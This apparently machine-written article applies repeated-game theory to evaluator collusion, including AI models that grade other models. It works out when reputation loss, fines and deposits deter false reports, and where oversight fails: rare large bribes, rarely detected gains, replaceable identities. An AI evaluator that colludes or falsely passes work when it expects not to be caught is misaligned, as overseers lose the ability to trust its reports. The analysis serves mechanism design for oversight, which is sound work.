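# Collusion between evaluators in repeated oversight: when the loss of future reputation outweighs the present gain

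## The setting and the game theory it needs

Collusion between evaluators is an agreement, explicit or tacit, to report falsely or skip checking for the benefit of those who agree. An evaluator is any person, firm or AI system that reports on someone's work to an overseer, who relies on the report. Shareholders oversee auditors in this sense, conference organisers oversee referees, and AI developers oversee the models they use to grade other models' output. An overseer that employs the same evaluators repeatedly can make their later income depend on their record, so that an evaluator who colludes today risks future earnings. Repeated-game theory provides a way to compare that future loss with the present gain. It also explains how evaluators who expect to deal with each other again can sustain a corrupt agreement.

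### One batch of work, two evaluators

Suppose a company buys a batch of software from a supplier every week and cannot judge the quality itself. It pays two evaluators, A and B, to inspect each batch, and accepts the batch only if both pass it. For simplicity, assume every batch is bad and the supplier offers each evaluator 10 if the batch is accepted. Each evaluator can report honestly or pass the bad batch.

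The company sees two reports but not the side payments, and it learns the true quality only later, if at all. The probability p that a collusive pass comes to light and the company traces it to the evaluator is 0.2. The company cannot control the supplier's offer, but it can change the evaluators' pay, the frequency of audits, the penalties, and who inspects next week's batch. It currently pays a trusted evaluator 5 a week more than a distrusted one, and this difference is the reputation rent r. The collusion gain g is 10.

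Now suppose the company buys a single batch and then closes down. A and B draw the same pay whatever they report, and any discovery comes too late to cost them anything, so the probability of detection doesn't matter. Passing the batch can bring 10 and honesty brings nothing extra, so a single round favours collusion unless the company makes collusion costly in that same round.

How strongly it favours collusion depends on the terms of the bribe. In the table below, the supplier pays A for a signature whether or not the batch gets through, but pays B only if it does. Each cell gives A's gain, then B's.

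| | B passes the batch | B reports honestly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A passes the batch | 10, 10 | 10, 0 |
| A reports honestly | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. For A, passing strictly dominates honesty, because A gets 10 instead of 0 in both columns. One action weakly dominates another if it never gives less and sometimes gives more. For B, passing only weakly dominates honesty, because B gains 10 from passing when A passes and nothing when A is honest. So A has a reason to collude regardless of what A expects from B, but B has no reason to collude if B expects A to be honest.

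A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In the table, the only equilibrium is for both evaluators to pass the batch. If the supplier offered both of them B's terms, there would be a second equilibrium in which both report honestly. Neither would gain by switching alone, because a lone false report earns nothing, but each would be 10 better off if both switched. The definition covers only changes by one player, so an equilibrium can still leave two evaluators with a reason to collude.

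Some forms of collusion fail in a single round for a different reason. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, model reviewers at machine learning conferences who find each other through public posts, arrange to review each other's papers and promise each other inflated scores. Once a reviewer has the partner's paper, writing the inflated review takes effort, risks a sanction and does not help the reviewer's own paper, whose score the partner decides separately. Suppose, for illustration, that receiving an inflated score adds 10 to a reviewer's payoff and writing one subtracts 2. If the partner inflates, honesty yields 10 and inflating yields 8; if the partner is honest, honesty yields 0 and inflating yields −2. Honesty strictly dominates, and Xing and Brian show that this holds however valuable the inflated score is. Yet both reviewers would prefer mutual inflation, at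 8 each, to mutual honesty, at 0, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which collusion takes the place of cooperation.

The two cases differ in who delivers the gain. The supplier rewards A directly for A's own false report, but the reviewer's reward must come from the other colluder, who has no reason to provide it if the two never meet again.

### Repeating the round

The stage game is the game the evaluators play in a single week, and the repeated game is the whole sequence of weeks. A history is the record of what everyone has done so far, for example "both honest in week one, only A honest in week two". Two evaluators with two actions each have four possible outcomes a week, so there are 16 possible histories before week three and more than a million before week eleven. A strategy in the repeated game is a complete plan, with an action for every possible history.

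A player may see much less than the full history, and it can condition its actions only on what it sees. The company in the example never sees who took money. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, studies networks in which independent providers supply hardware, such as storage or wireless coverage, in return for rewards set by a protocol. A provider's public history consists of its reputation tiers and pass-or-fail audit results, while its conduct stays private.

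Discounting puts payoffs from different weeks on one scale. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value now of one unit received next week. With δ = 0.95, a payment of 5 every week forever, starting today, is worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. *Notes for Economics 200c* (Ali, 2011), a set of lecture notes on repeated games, gives two interpretations of δ, impatience and the probability that the game continues to another round. In a weekly game, δ must mostly reflect the probability of continuation. If 0.95 reflected only impatience, a payment due in a year would be worth about 7% of its face value, which is implausible for an audit firm. As a continuation probability, 0.95 means the arrangement has a one-in-twenty chance of ending each week and an expected life of 20 weeks.

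A known end also differs from an uncertain one because everyone knows that no future rent is at stake in the last week. An evaluator then faces the single round described above, and the effect can spread to earlier weeks. *Lecture 15* of an MIT course on game theory (Ozdaglar, 2010) proves that if a stage game has only one pure-strategy equilibrium and the players repeat it a known, finite number of times, a rational solution has them play that equilibrium in every round. The effect spreads less fully if the overseer has committed to paying rents according to past conduct, because next week's rent is then still at stake in every week but the last.

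That theorem takes a rational solution to be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame is what remains of the game after a given history. A set of strategies is subgame-perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players would never reach by following it. Suppose the company threatens to re-inspect every batch forever if A and B once disagree. Honest evaluators never disagree, so the company never has to carry out the threat, and the arrangement can be a Nash equilibrium. But if full re-inspection costs more than it saves, the company would drop the threat after a disagreement, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. Ozdaglar gives a starker example, in which a payoff of 6 a round depends on a punishment that would make the punisher lose 100 in every round afterwards.

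Overseers can avoid this problem by giving up their discretion. In Qazi's networks, code automatically takes a provider's deposit and lowers its tier after a failed audit, even if the punishment is in no one's interest at the time. A human overseer with a budget and a backlog is less able to commit to punishment.

An action that is dominant in the stage game need not be dominant in the repeated game, as Mailath and Samuelson (2013) note in passing in *Reputations in Repeated Games*. In an example from Ozdaglar, two players each have three actions, and the best strictly dominates the other two. They earn 2 each if both choose it. But if δ is at least ½, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both choose the second-best action forever and earn 1 each, because switching to the best action triggers a round of the worst action. So even if an overseer makes honesty strictly dominant within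 each week, evaluators may not be honest over many weeks.

### The one-shot deviation principle

The one-shot deviation principle lets us avoid checking a strategy against every alternative plan, which would be impractical given the number of histories. As Ali states it, a set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player, after any history, gains by departing from their strategy in that single round and following it again afterwards.

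If such a departure is profitable, the strategies are not an equilibrium in that subgame. The converse needs discounting. Suppose that a plan with collusion in infinitely many weeks beats honesty by 1 in present value. In the example, an evaluator's weekly payoff, measured from the pay of a distrusted evaluator, lies between 0 and 15 (a rent of 5 plus a bribe of 10). Everything after the first T weeks can therefore change the total by at most 0.95^T × 15/(1 − 0.95), or 300 × 0.95^T, which is less than 0.5 at T = 125. So a shorter plan that copies the original for 125 weeks and then returns to honesty still beats honesty by more than 0.5.

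The remaining step is to work backwards from the last departure in the shorter plan. If that departure raises the payoff on its own, it is the profitable one-shot deviation. If it does not, deleting it leaves the plan at least as good, and the same test applies to the departure before it. One of the departures tested must raise the payoff, because otherwise the plan as a whole could not have done better than honesty.

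Without discounting, the argument can fail. Suppose a prize goes only to an evaluator who colludes every week forever. Compared with lifelong honesty, colluding for one week, or even a thousand, gains nothing, so the one-shot test finds no profitable deviation, even though colluding forever wins the prize. A property called continuity at infinity rules out such cases. It means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the total payoff, and Ali notes that discounting guarantees it. *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) observes that the continuity assumptions in the standard proofs for infinite games amount to discounting beyond some horizon, and it proves a version of the principle under a different condition.

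The words "after any history" matter because a strategy can pass the test on the honest path and fail it elsewhere. Suppose an evaluator's strategy is "report honestly every week, whatever has happened", and the company permanently withdraws the rent after one detected false report but keeps sending that evaluator work. For a trusted evaluator, the risk to the rent may well outweigh the bribe (the next section works out when). In the week after a detection, however, the evaluator has no rent left to lose and the supplier still offers 10, so collusion pays and the strategy fails the test. In practice, the company has also placed an evaluator with nothing to lose alongside one it still trusts.

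The company could stop using distrusted evaluators permanently, or it could let them regain trust. Qazi does the latter with probation tiers. Each passed audit moves a provider up one tier, and any failure sends it back to the lowest. He requires honest service to be at least as good for the provider as every alternative, at every tier and under all private conditions it might face, such as a week of faulty hardware. A provider on probation still has something to lose as long as the higher tiers pay enough more.

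A subgame can begin only where the players share knowledge of what has happened, and evaluators who hide their conduct rarely reach such a point. The usual replacement for subgame perfection is *sequential equilibrium*, in which each player acts optimally given explicit beliefs about the hidden past, and those beliefs must be consistent with the strategies. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) uses it for an audit game with an infinite horizon, and its proof that an equilibrium exists uses the same discounting argument to cut long deviations short. The one-shot test still works in this setting. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) recounts that Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth showed in 1996 how to derive optimality given beliefs from the one-shot test, with continuity at infinity again covering the infinite case.

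### Two readings of "deviation"

A deviation is a departure from some baseline strategy, and authors choose different baselines. For Qazi, the baseline is honest service, and a deviation is shirking or faking. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), the baseline is a collusive path, and a deviation is a betrayal of the other colluders, who then retaliate. Both compare a present gain with a later loss, so the formulas look alike, but the overseer wants that loss to be large in Qazi's case, to deter shirking and faking, and small when the players are already colluding, so that they gain by betraying each other and the agreement breaks down.

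From here on, "deviation" means leaving honesty in order to collude, and "betrayal" means breaking a collusive agreement. A one-shot deviation is a single week of collusion followed by a return to honest reports. Equilibrium tests change one player's strategy at a time. Under the supplier's offer to B, an evaluator who deviates alone earns nothing, so these tests make honesty look safer than it is. The cautious method assumes that a willing partner is always available and credits a deviating evaluator with the full gain of 10.

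### Two meanings of "reputation"

In the company's case, reputation is a score that affects an evaluator's pay. The company decides which evaluators count as trusted, how much they are paid for it and how a detected false report changes their standing. Qazi's tiers work the same way. The incentive does not depend on the evaluator's character, so a thoroughly cynical evaluator responds to the score as well as anyone, provided the rent is large enough.

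The other meaning is a belief about what kind of evaluator someone is. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, distinguishes expecting an agent to do something from believing an agent to be something. He prefers to call the first trust, which rests on repetition and punishment, and reserves "reputation" for the second, which rests on updating from evidence. Mailath and Samuelson make a similar distinction and give an example in which it changes the possible outcomes. A firm chooses high or low effort, and each customer decides how far to rely on it. The firm earns 2 a round if it works hard for trusting customers and 1 if it shirks and they expect it to. If customers know the firm's motives, a sufficiently patient firm can earn anything from 1 to 2 in equilibrium, and years of hard work give customers no reason in the theory to expect more of it. If there is instead a small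 chance that the firm is of a type that always works hard, outcomes near 1 are no longer equilibria for a patient enough firm. An ordinary firm can now imitate the hard-working type, and every round of unexpected effort strengthens customers' belief that they are dealing with that type.

A belief is harder for an overseer to use as a penalty than a score, because the evidence determines how far the belief falls. Suppose that audits mistakenly flag honest evaluators in 2% of weeks and flag corrupt ones in 20%. By Bayes' rule, one flag lowers clients' belief that an evaluator is honest from 50% to about 9%, but from 99% only to about 91%. An evaluator with a long clean record can therefore lose little from a single detection. With a score, the overseer can attach the same loss of rent to a flag for both evaluators. The reputation rent r, and the reputation loss that the next section derives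 from it, refer to the score.

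## The condition under which future loss deters present collusion

Evaluator A starts the week with a trusted score and an offer of g from the supplier for passing a bad batch. If A colludes, it gains g, pays any immediate cost c, and still draws the rent r for that week, because its pay arrives before the company learns anything about the batch. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes the same timing in networks that sell answers from AI models. These networks pay on delivery and audit afterwards, because waiting for an audit would slow down every answer.

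The company detects the false report with probability p and, if it does, stops using A from the next week on. A then earns what a distrusted evaluator earns elsewhere, which is zero on the scale used here. The company has to drop A altogether, because A would otherwise have no rent left to lose and would keep taking bribes. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, make the same point about employers who cannot watch their workers all the time. Their firms dismiss anyone they catch shirking, because a worker whose wage they only cut would shirk again.

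### The inequality

If A is honest every week from now on, it earns r + δr + δ²r + … = r/(1−δ). If A colludes this week and is honest afterwards, it earns r + g − c now. From next week on, it earns the same rents as before, worth δr/(1−δ) today, with probability 1−p, and nothing with probability p. Its expected total is therefore r + g − c + (1−p)δr/(1−δ).

This week's rent appears in both totals and cancels. Honesty is strictly better when

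pδr/(1−δ) > g − c.

The left-hand side is the detection probability times the reputation loss L = δr/(1−δ), the present value of the rents A would forfeit. The right-hand side is the net gain from colluding once.

In the example, with c = 0 and δ = 0.95, L is 95 and the expected loss from colluding is 0.2 × 95 = 19, which exceeds the gain of 10. Honesty is worth 100 and a single week of collusion is worth 15 + 0.8 × 95 = 91, so A stays honest. At δ = 0.9, L falls to 45 and the expected loss falls to 9, which is less than the gain. Honesty is then worth 50 and a single week of collusion is worth 51, so A colludes.

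If δ is the probability that the arrangement survives another week, the expected number of weeks after this one is δ/(1−δ). Each of those weeks adds pr, which is 1 in the example, to the expected loss. Deterring a bribe of 10 therefore requires more than ten expected future weeks. There are 19 at δ = 0.95, which is enough, but only nine at δ = 0.9.

To find the critical discount factor, multiply both sides by 1−δ and collect the terms in δ, which gives δ(g − c + pr) > g − c. As long as g exceeds c, honesty is strictly better when

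δ > (g−c)/((g−c)+pr).

In the example the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.909.

| δ | Expected future weeks | Reputation loss L | Expected loss pL | Better for A when g = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 4 | 20 | 4 | Collusion |
| 0.90 | 9 | 45 | 9 | Collusion |
| 10/11 | 10 | 50 | 10 | Indifferent |
| 0.95 | 19 | 95 | 19 | Honesty |
| 0.99 | 99 | 495 | 99 | Honesty |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of g − c to pr. Doubling the detection probability, doubling the rent or halving the bribe therefore lowers it to the same value, 5/6, or about 0.833. If p and r are both positive and the loss is permanent, some δ below 1 is always high enough to deter collusion, but it may be unrealistic. With p = 0.01 the threshold is 0.995, which requires an arrangement with an expected life of 201 weeks.

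The expected loss rises steeply as δ approaches 1, so small errors in estimating δ matter. Shang and colleagues estimate it for operators on EigenLayer, a system in which operators pledge deposits to back outside services. They multiply the chance that an operator stays another day by a small allowance for the cost of tied-up capital, and get a daily δ between 0.92 and 0.98. But they also report that operators have a 0.5% to 1.5% chance of leaving each day, which by their formula implies a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995. With the p and r of the example, the first range gives expected losses between 11.5 and 49, and the second between about 65 and 194. Either range is enough to deter a bribe of 10, but only the second is enough to deter a bribe of 60.

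The inequality is a repeated version of an older rule about crime, which compares the gain from an offence with the probability of punishment times its severity. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace that rule to Gary Becker (1968) and note that Becker and George Stigler later extended it to the pay of enforcers. They apply it to an AI model whose answers a second model may audit. The first model's incentive to behave well is the audit probability times the difference in reward between a good verdict and a bad one, minus whatever it gains from misbehaving. That penalty arrives in the same round, so the calculation does not include δ. When the penalty is the loss of future rents, the calculation depends on how long the evaluator expects those rents to last.

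### Colluding every week until detection

The calculation so far assumes that A returns to honesty after one week. A corrupt evaluator might well plan to keep going until the company catches it. Each week it would earn r + g − c, and it would reach the next week with its score intact with probability 1−p. The value V of this plan satisfies V = r + g − c + δ(1−p)V, so

V = (r+g−c)/(1−δ(1−p)).

At δ = 0.95, colluding is worth V = 15/0.24 = 62.5, well below the 100 from honesty. At δ = 0.9, colluding is worth 15/0.28, or about 53.6, which is more than the 50 from honesty. At δ = 10/11, both plans are worth exactly 55. In general, honesty is worth more than colluding (r/(1−δ) > V) when r(1−δ+δp) > (r+g−c)(1−δ). Subtracting r(1−δ) from both sides gives the earlier inequality, pδr > (g−c)(1−δ).

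The threshold is the same for a persistent colluder as for one that colludes once, even though the persistent colluder collects many bribes and the other only one. As long as A still has its trusted score, every week brings the same rent, the same offer and the same chance of detection. Let D be the change in A's payoff from colluding once instead of staying honest, so that D = (g−c) − pδr/(1−δ). A plan to collude for three weeks differs from a plan to collude for two only in the third week, and only if A has escaped detection in the first two, so the longer plan adds [δ(1−p)]² × D. Every extra week adds D times a positive number. Colluding until detection therefore changes the payoff by D/(1−δ(1−p)) in total, which has the same sign as D.

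At δ = 0.95, A loses 9 from a single week of collusion and 37.5 from the persistent plan. At δ = 0.9, A gains 1 from a single week and about 3.6 from the persistent plan. The one-week test shows whether an evaluator gains from collusion, but it understates the total gain or loss for one that intends to continue.

Economists have derived the same condition for employees in both ways. Shapiro and Stiglitz compare the lifetime value of always shirking with that of never shirking. A worker chooses to work if the effort saved by shirking is at most the detection rate times the rent from the job, divided by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which workers leave for other reasons. Acemoglu (2024) derives their condition from the one-shot deviation principle instead, in the lecture slides *Efficiency Wages*. The sum of the interest and departure rates corresponds to (1−δ)/δ in the company's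 case. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that employers must pay more where workers are likely to leave soon anyway, just as the company must pay a larger rent if it may close.

Colluding once and colluding every week share a threshold only because A either keeps its full rent or loses it and leaves. Suppose instead that each detection permanently cuts A's current rent by 60% and the company keeps using A. The first time A colludes, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.95 × 3/0.05 = 11.4, which exceeds the bribe of 10, so colluding for a single week leaves A worse off. After one detection, the rent is down to 2 and the expected loss from colluding again is only about 4.6, while the bribe is still 10. Under these terms, an evaluator that colludes every week earns bribes worth 200 and rents worth about 30, compared with 100 from honesty.

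In the networks Shang and colleagues study, a provider saves money on every query by running a cheaper model than the customer paid for, and each failed audit takes a fixed fraction of its remaining deposit. The usual security test is whether the expected penalty on the full deposit covers the saving from one query. They prove that if the penalty only just covers the saving, a provider that cheats on every query earns more than an honest one, because the penalties shrink with the deposit while the saving stays the same. To prevent this, the expected penalty at the start must exceed the saving by a factor of 1 + δh/(1−δ), where δ is the provider's discount factor and h is the chance of an audit times the fraction of the deposit it takes. With audits on 1% of queries, a 20% penalty and δ = 0.95, the factor is only about 1.04, but it grows without limit as δ approaches 1. A more patient provider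 is therefore harder to deter, because it gives more weight to the profits it makes after its deposit has shrunk.

This is consistent with the one-shot deviation principle, because the one-shot test fails after histories in which the deposit is already small. Shang and colleagues also show that the simple test is enough if one failed audit takes the whole deposit and ends the relationship. Real networks avoid such a harsh rule partly because their audits sometimes flag honest providers, a problem discussed in a later section.

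### Exclusion for a limited time

The company may not want to exclude A permanently, for instance if few people can inspect its software. Suppose that it excludes a detected evaluator for T weeks and then restores the trusted score. A loses the rent in each of those weeks and nothing afterwards, so its expected loss is

pr(δ + δ² + … + δ^T) = prδ(1−δ^T)/(1−δ).

At δ = 0.95 this equals 19 × (1 − 0.95^T). The expected loss is about 9.7 for a 14-week exclusion and 10.2 for a 15-week exclusion, so the exclusion must last at least 15 weeks to deter a bribe of 10. As before, the threshold is the same whether A colludes once or in every active week, because A returns from each exclusion to its starting position.

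Each term in the sum is less than 1, so the expected loss is always below prT, and it approaches prT as δ approaches 1. In the example, pr is 1, so A's expected loss from a ten-week exclusion is below 10, which is too little to deter collusion at any discount factor. Under permanent exclusion, by contrast, a high enough δ can make up for a low rent or rare detection. With a fixed T, a high δ can deter collusion only if T exceeds (g−c)/(pr), so the company must set T above that threshold.

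| Length of exclusion | Lowest δ that deters a bribe of 10 (approximate) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 weeks or less | None |
| 11 weeks | 0.984 |
| 15 weeks | 0.947 |
| 20 weeks | 0.928 |
| 30 weeks | 0.915 |
| Permanent | 0.909 |

Lengthening an exclusion has diminishing returns. Going from 11 weeks to 20 lowers the required δ by more than 0.05, while going from 30 weeks to a permanent ban lowers it by less than 0.01. An overseer reluctant to ban evaluators for life can therefore set a long but finite term and lose little deterrence.

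These figures assume that the supplier has no reason to bribe A during the exclusion, because A inspects nothing. An evaluator on probation keeps working at lower pay, so it can still be bribed. Take a ladder of 15 probation tiers like Qazi's, none of which pays the rent. A trusted evaluator has the same expected loss as before, 10.2, provided it would be honest on probation. But an evaluator already on the bottom tier has far less to lose, because a failed audit only postpones its return to full pay from week 15 to week 16. It forfeits one week's rent of 5, which is worth about 2.3 today because it is so far off. With a detection probability of 0.2, the expected loss is less than 0.5, while the bribe is still 10.

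Qazi proves this in general for tiers with equal pay, showing that a longer probation weakens the incentive on the lowest tier. He recommends placing the whole pay rise immediately after the first passed audit, so that someone on the lowest tier loses it by failing the audit. In the company's case, this raises the expected loss on that tier only to 0.95, which is still far too little. Qazi's networks also hold a deposit, which a provider can lose on any tier. In one of his worked examples, the maximum deposit provides half of the deterrence needed and the pay gap between tiers provides the rest. A company without deposits does better to keep an evaluator caught colluding away from its batches until the exclusion is over.

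### When the stakes vary

The supplier has offered 10 every week so far, but it may offer much more for batches that matter more to it. A sees the offer before it reports, and the future rents it would lose do not depend on the size of that week's bribe. A will therefore be honest every week only if the expected loss exceeds the largest gain it may encounter, not just the average gain.

Suppose the supplier offers 100 in one week out of 50, on average. The average offer is then 11.8, which is below the expected loss of 19, but A still accepts the offer of 100 because it exceeds 19. The company could prevent this by raising δ alone to above 100/101, which means an arrangement with an expected life of more than 101 weeks, or by raising the weekly rent alone to above 26. Better detection alone cannot prevent it, because A's entire future rent is worth 95, so A would take 100 even if it were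 certain to lose its position.

A does best by staying honest in ordinary weeks and colluding only when the offer is large. This plan is worth about 130, compared with 100 for constant honesty and 70 for colluding every week until detection. The two tests agreed before, but they give different results when the stakes vary. A company that compared only constant honesty with constant collusion would conclude that it was safe. It would find the problem with the week-by-week test if it applied that test to the large offer as well as the ordinary one.

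Such an evaluator is also hard to spot. If δ is purely a survival probability, the company has only about a 7% chance of catching A before the arrangement ends, because large offers are rare and most false reports go undetected. The chance of a large bribe also makes A's position more valuable, which gives A more reason to report honestly in ordinary weeks. A long record of honest reports on small cases is therefore weak evidence about what an evaluator would do in a large one.

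A small gain can be harder to deter than a large one if it is less likely to be detected. Qazi divides the gain from each kind of cheating by how much it raises the chance of a failed audit. He requires the total penalty, the deposit plus the discounted loss of standing, to be at least as large as the highest of these ratios. In the company's case, the ordinary bribe has a ratio of 10/0.2 = 50, which is below the reputation loss of 95. A bribe of 4 for overlooking a defect that comes to light 3% of the time has a ratio of about 133, so A would accept it. Qazi proves that if a form of cheating does not make a failed audit more likely, no reward or deposit that depends only on passing or failing can deter it.

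### The same logic in price cartels

Large temptations are also hard to deter in price cartels, but there the temptation is to break the collusion. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, consider firms that keep prices high by threatening to compete fiercely if anyone undercuts the others. They find that undercutting, which is betrayal in the previous section's terms, is often most tempting when demand is high.

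Their working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), sets out the mechanism. In each period the firms first see how strong demand is and then choose their prices simultaneously, and the lowest price attracts the whole market. If N firms each earn a profit of Π at the cartel price, a firm that slightly undercuts the rest earns almost NΠ, a gain of almost (N−1)Π. All firms then price at cost forever, so the firm that undercut loses its expected future profits. Demand is independent from one period to the next, so this loss is the same in a boom as in a slump. Because only the gain grows with demand, the firms cannot sustain the monopoly price when demand is above some level.

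Suppose two firms form a cartel, and either would lose future profits worth 20 if it undercut the other. In a normal period, each earns 12 at the monopoly price and could gain another 12 by undercutting, which is less than the future loss, so the cartel holds. In a boom, each would earn 30 at the monopoly price and could gain another 30 by undercutting, so the cartel lowers its price until each firm earns only 20 and would no longer profit from undercutting. Prices therefore fall as demand rises beyond the critical level, even though no firm cheats or is punished. A lower discount factor reduces the future loss, so the cartel can sustain the monopoly price in fewer states of demand.

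The evidence from real markets is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point to American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s, and the price of cement, which tended to fall in booms and rise in recessions. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions, but it did find that prices moved against the business cycle more strongly in industries with high profit margins, as the model predicts. Knittel and Lepore (2006) show theoretically, in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, that the pattern can survive when demand follows a predictable cycle and firms choose their capacity in advance. This work on price-setting firms lends some support to the idea that a fixed future loss restrains people less when the present gain is unusually large, but it does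 not show how strongly evaluators respond.

A cartel can reduce the temptation in a boom by lowering its own price. The company cannot lower the supplier's offer, but it can limit how much depends on any one report, for instance by dividing a large order among several evaluators so that none can earn more than 19 by passing a bad part. It can also audit large cases more often, if it can recognise them. When the reputation loss is 95, deterring a bribe of 40 requires a detection probability above 0.42, and deterring one of 80 requires a probability above 0.84. To deter a bribe above 95, the company would have to raise the rent, lengthen the relationship or add a penalty that falls in the same week.

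## When an immediate cost is needed and when it is not

A large enough cost in the same week can deter even the rare offer of 100. Solving the deterrence inequality for c gives the size it needs:

c > g − pδr/(1−δ).

For the offer of 100, the immediate cost c must exceed 100 − 19 = 81 to keep A honest, where 19 is the expected future loss. For the ordinary offer of 10, that loss already exceeds the gain, so A is honest even if c is zero. In general, honesty is strictly better for A whenever c exceeds g − pδr/(1−δ), the gain minus the expected future loss.

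Some immediate costs are certain, such as the effort of arranging the collusion. Others depend on detection. A fine F that A pays only if the company catches it has an expected cost of pF. Putting pF in place of c and dividing by p gives

F + L > g/p.

The left-hand side is everything A loses if the company catches A. In the example this must exceed 50, and each unit of reputation loss reduces the fine the company needs to impose by one unit. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, find the same trade-off for the deposits that providers of computing power pledge.

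| δ | Reputation loss L | Expected loss pL | Immediate cost must exceed | Or fine on detection must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 95 | 19 | None needed | None needed |
| 0.90 | 45 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 45 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

The expected loss from colluding must exceed the gain, not just equal it. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the company holds back A's weekly rent until it has audited the batch. Detection now also costs A this week's 5, which adds an expected cost of 1, just enough to make A indifferent between honesty and collusion. The theory then does not predict which A will choose. Adding a fine of any size would make honesty the better choice for A.

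Becker and Stigler's model of corruptible enforcers, such as police and auditors, uses pay in a similar way, as Olken describes in *Corruption Lecture* (2017). An enforcer caught taking bribes gets the outside wage instead of the official one, so the difference between the two works like a fine. If the company relied on this alone, with no later weeks to lose, it would have to hold back more than 50 in pay.

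### Ties

Suppose the supplier withdraws its offer, so that g = 0. If B also passes the bad batch, nobody looks at it again, so p = 0 and A neither gains nor loses by passing it. If B reports honestly, the disagreement leads to an inspection, so p = 0.2 and A's expected loss from passing the batch is 19.

Passing the batch is therefore only weakly dominated, and "both pass" is a Nash equilibrium even though neither evaluator gains from it. An immediate cost of 0.01 changes A's payoffs from passing from 0 and −19 to −0.01 and −19.01, so honesty strictly dominates and "both pass" is no longer an equilibrium. If p were zero whatever B did, the two actions would always give A the same payoff, and neither would even weakly dominate the other. An immediate cost of 0.01 would again make honesty strictly dominant.

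A token cost works here only because there is no gain to offset. With g = 10 and p = 0, A would still be 9.99 better off colluding after bearing that cost.

### When there is little future to lose

If the company hires an evaluator only once, δ = 0 and the company needs an immediate cost above 10 or a fine above 50. An evaluator that works once for each of many companies still has a reputation to lose if those companies share its record. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) distinguish repetition, which makes people think about future dealings with the same partner, from reputation, which makes them think about future dealings with others who will hear what they did.

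Impatience has much the same effect as a short relationship. An evaluator that badly needs cash this month may discount next week's income by half (δ = 0.5), and the fine then has to exceed 45. Such an evaluator may also be unable to pay a fine, which is a reason to take a deposit beforehand.

But a deposit can penalize collusion with a delay. If the audit takes a week, an honest evaluator gets its money back a week later. An impatient evaluator with δ = 0.5 values that repayment at half, so the deposit must exceed 90 to deter collusion as well as an immediate fine of 45. If δ is low only because the company may close, and a third party holds the money and returns it whether or not the company closes, this problem doesn't arise. Deposits therefore work better for short relationships than for impatient evaluators.

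When detection is impossible, neither fines nor lost rents deter collusion, because both are multiplied by p, which is zero. The company must then impose a cost above 10 that A bears whether or not anyone finds out, for instance by making it laborious for the supplier to reach the evaluators. When detection is possible but rare, a fine can work in principle. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.95, the total loss on detection must exceed 1,000. The reputation loss supplies 95 of this, so the fine must exceed 905, or 181 weeks of rent.

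Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, ask why firms spend heavily on catching dishonest employees when the simplest economic theories of crime recommend very little monitoring and very large penalties. They find two explanations most plausible: the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts, and harsh punishment damages morale. If the company faces similar limits, it will have to rely on better detection. At δ = 0.95, raising p from 0.01 to just above 10/95 (about 0.105) removes the need for any fine.

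### Identities that can be replaced

The loss of reputation deters A only if A cannot come back under another name. If A can register as a new evaluator the day after its dismissal, and the company trusts newcomers at once, A loses no future gains by being dismissed. The company then needs the same fine as for a one-time evaluator, even though the relationship may last for years and δ may be close to 1.

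Friedman and Resnick study this problem in online communities. In their model, people meet at random each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to each name, but not who is behind it. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves and an equal number of newcomers replaces them.

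If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who has just misbehaved. But if new names are free, a player can defect, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer. One remedy is to impose dues on newcomers, who must cooperate with established players even though those players are allowed to defect against them some of the time. A player who changes names faces the dues again, so keeping a good name is worth more than one profitable defection.

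The dues reduce the average payoff by a fraction α/(2−α). With α = 0.05, which gives an expected stay of 20 rounds as in the company's arrangement, the reduction is about 2.6%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, so some distrust of honest newcomers is unavoidable when people can easily take new names.

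Newcomers would have to give up more in the company's case than in the model. Every defection is visible in the model, so the dues need only offset one gain. The company catches one false report in five, so a new identity must cost A more than five times the bribe. The company could impose this cost by making newcomers wait before they inspect any batches. The calculation is the same as for a temporary exclusion, so the wait must last at least 15 weeks. An honest newcomer then loses rents worth about 54, out of a position worth 100.

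The company could charge an entry fee instead. A caught evaluator pays it again a week later, so at δ = 0.95 the fee must exceed 50/0.95, or about 52.6. An honest evaluator would still pay that for a position worth 100. At δ = 0.9 the fee must exceed 55.6, but the position is worth only 50, so nobody who intends to be honest would apply. A refundable deposit avoids this problem because honest evaluators get it back.

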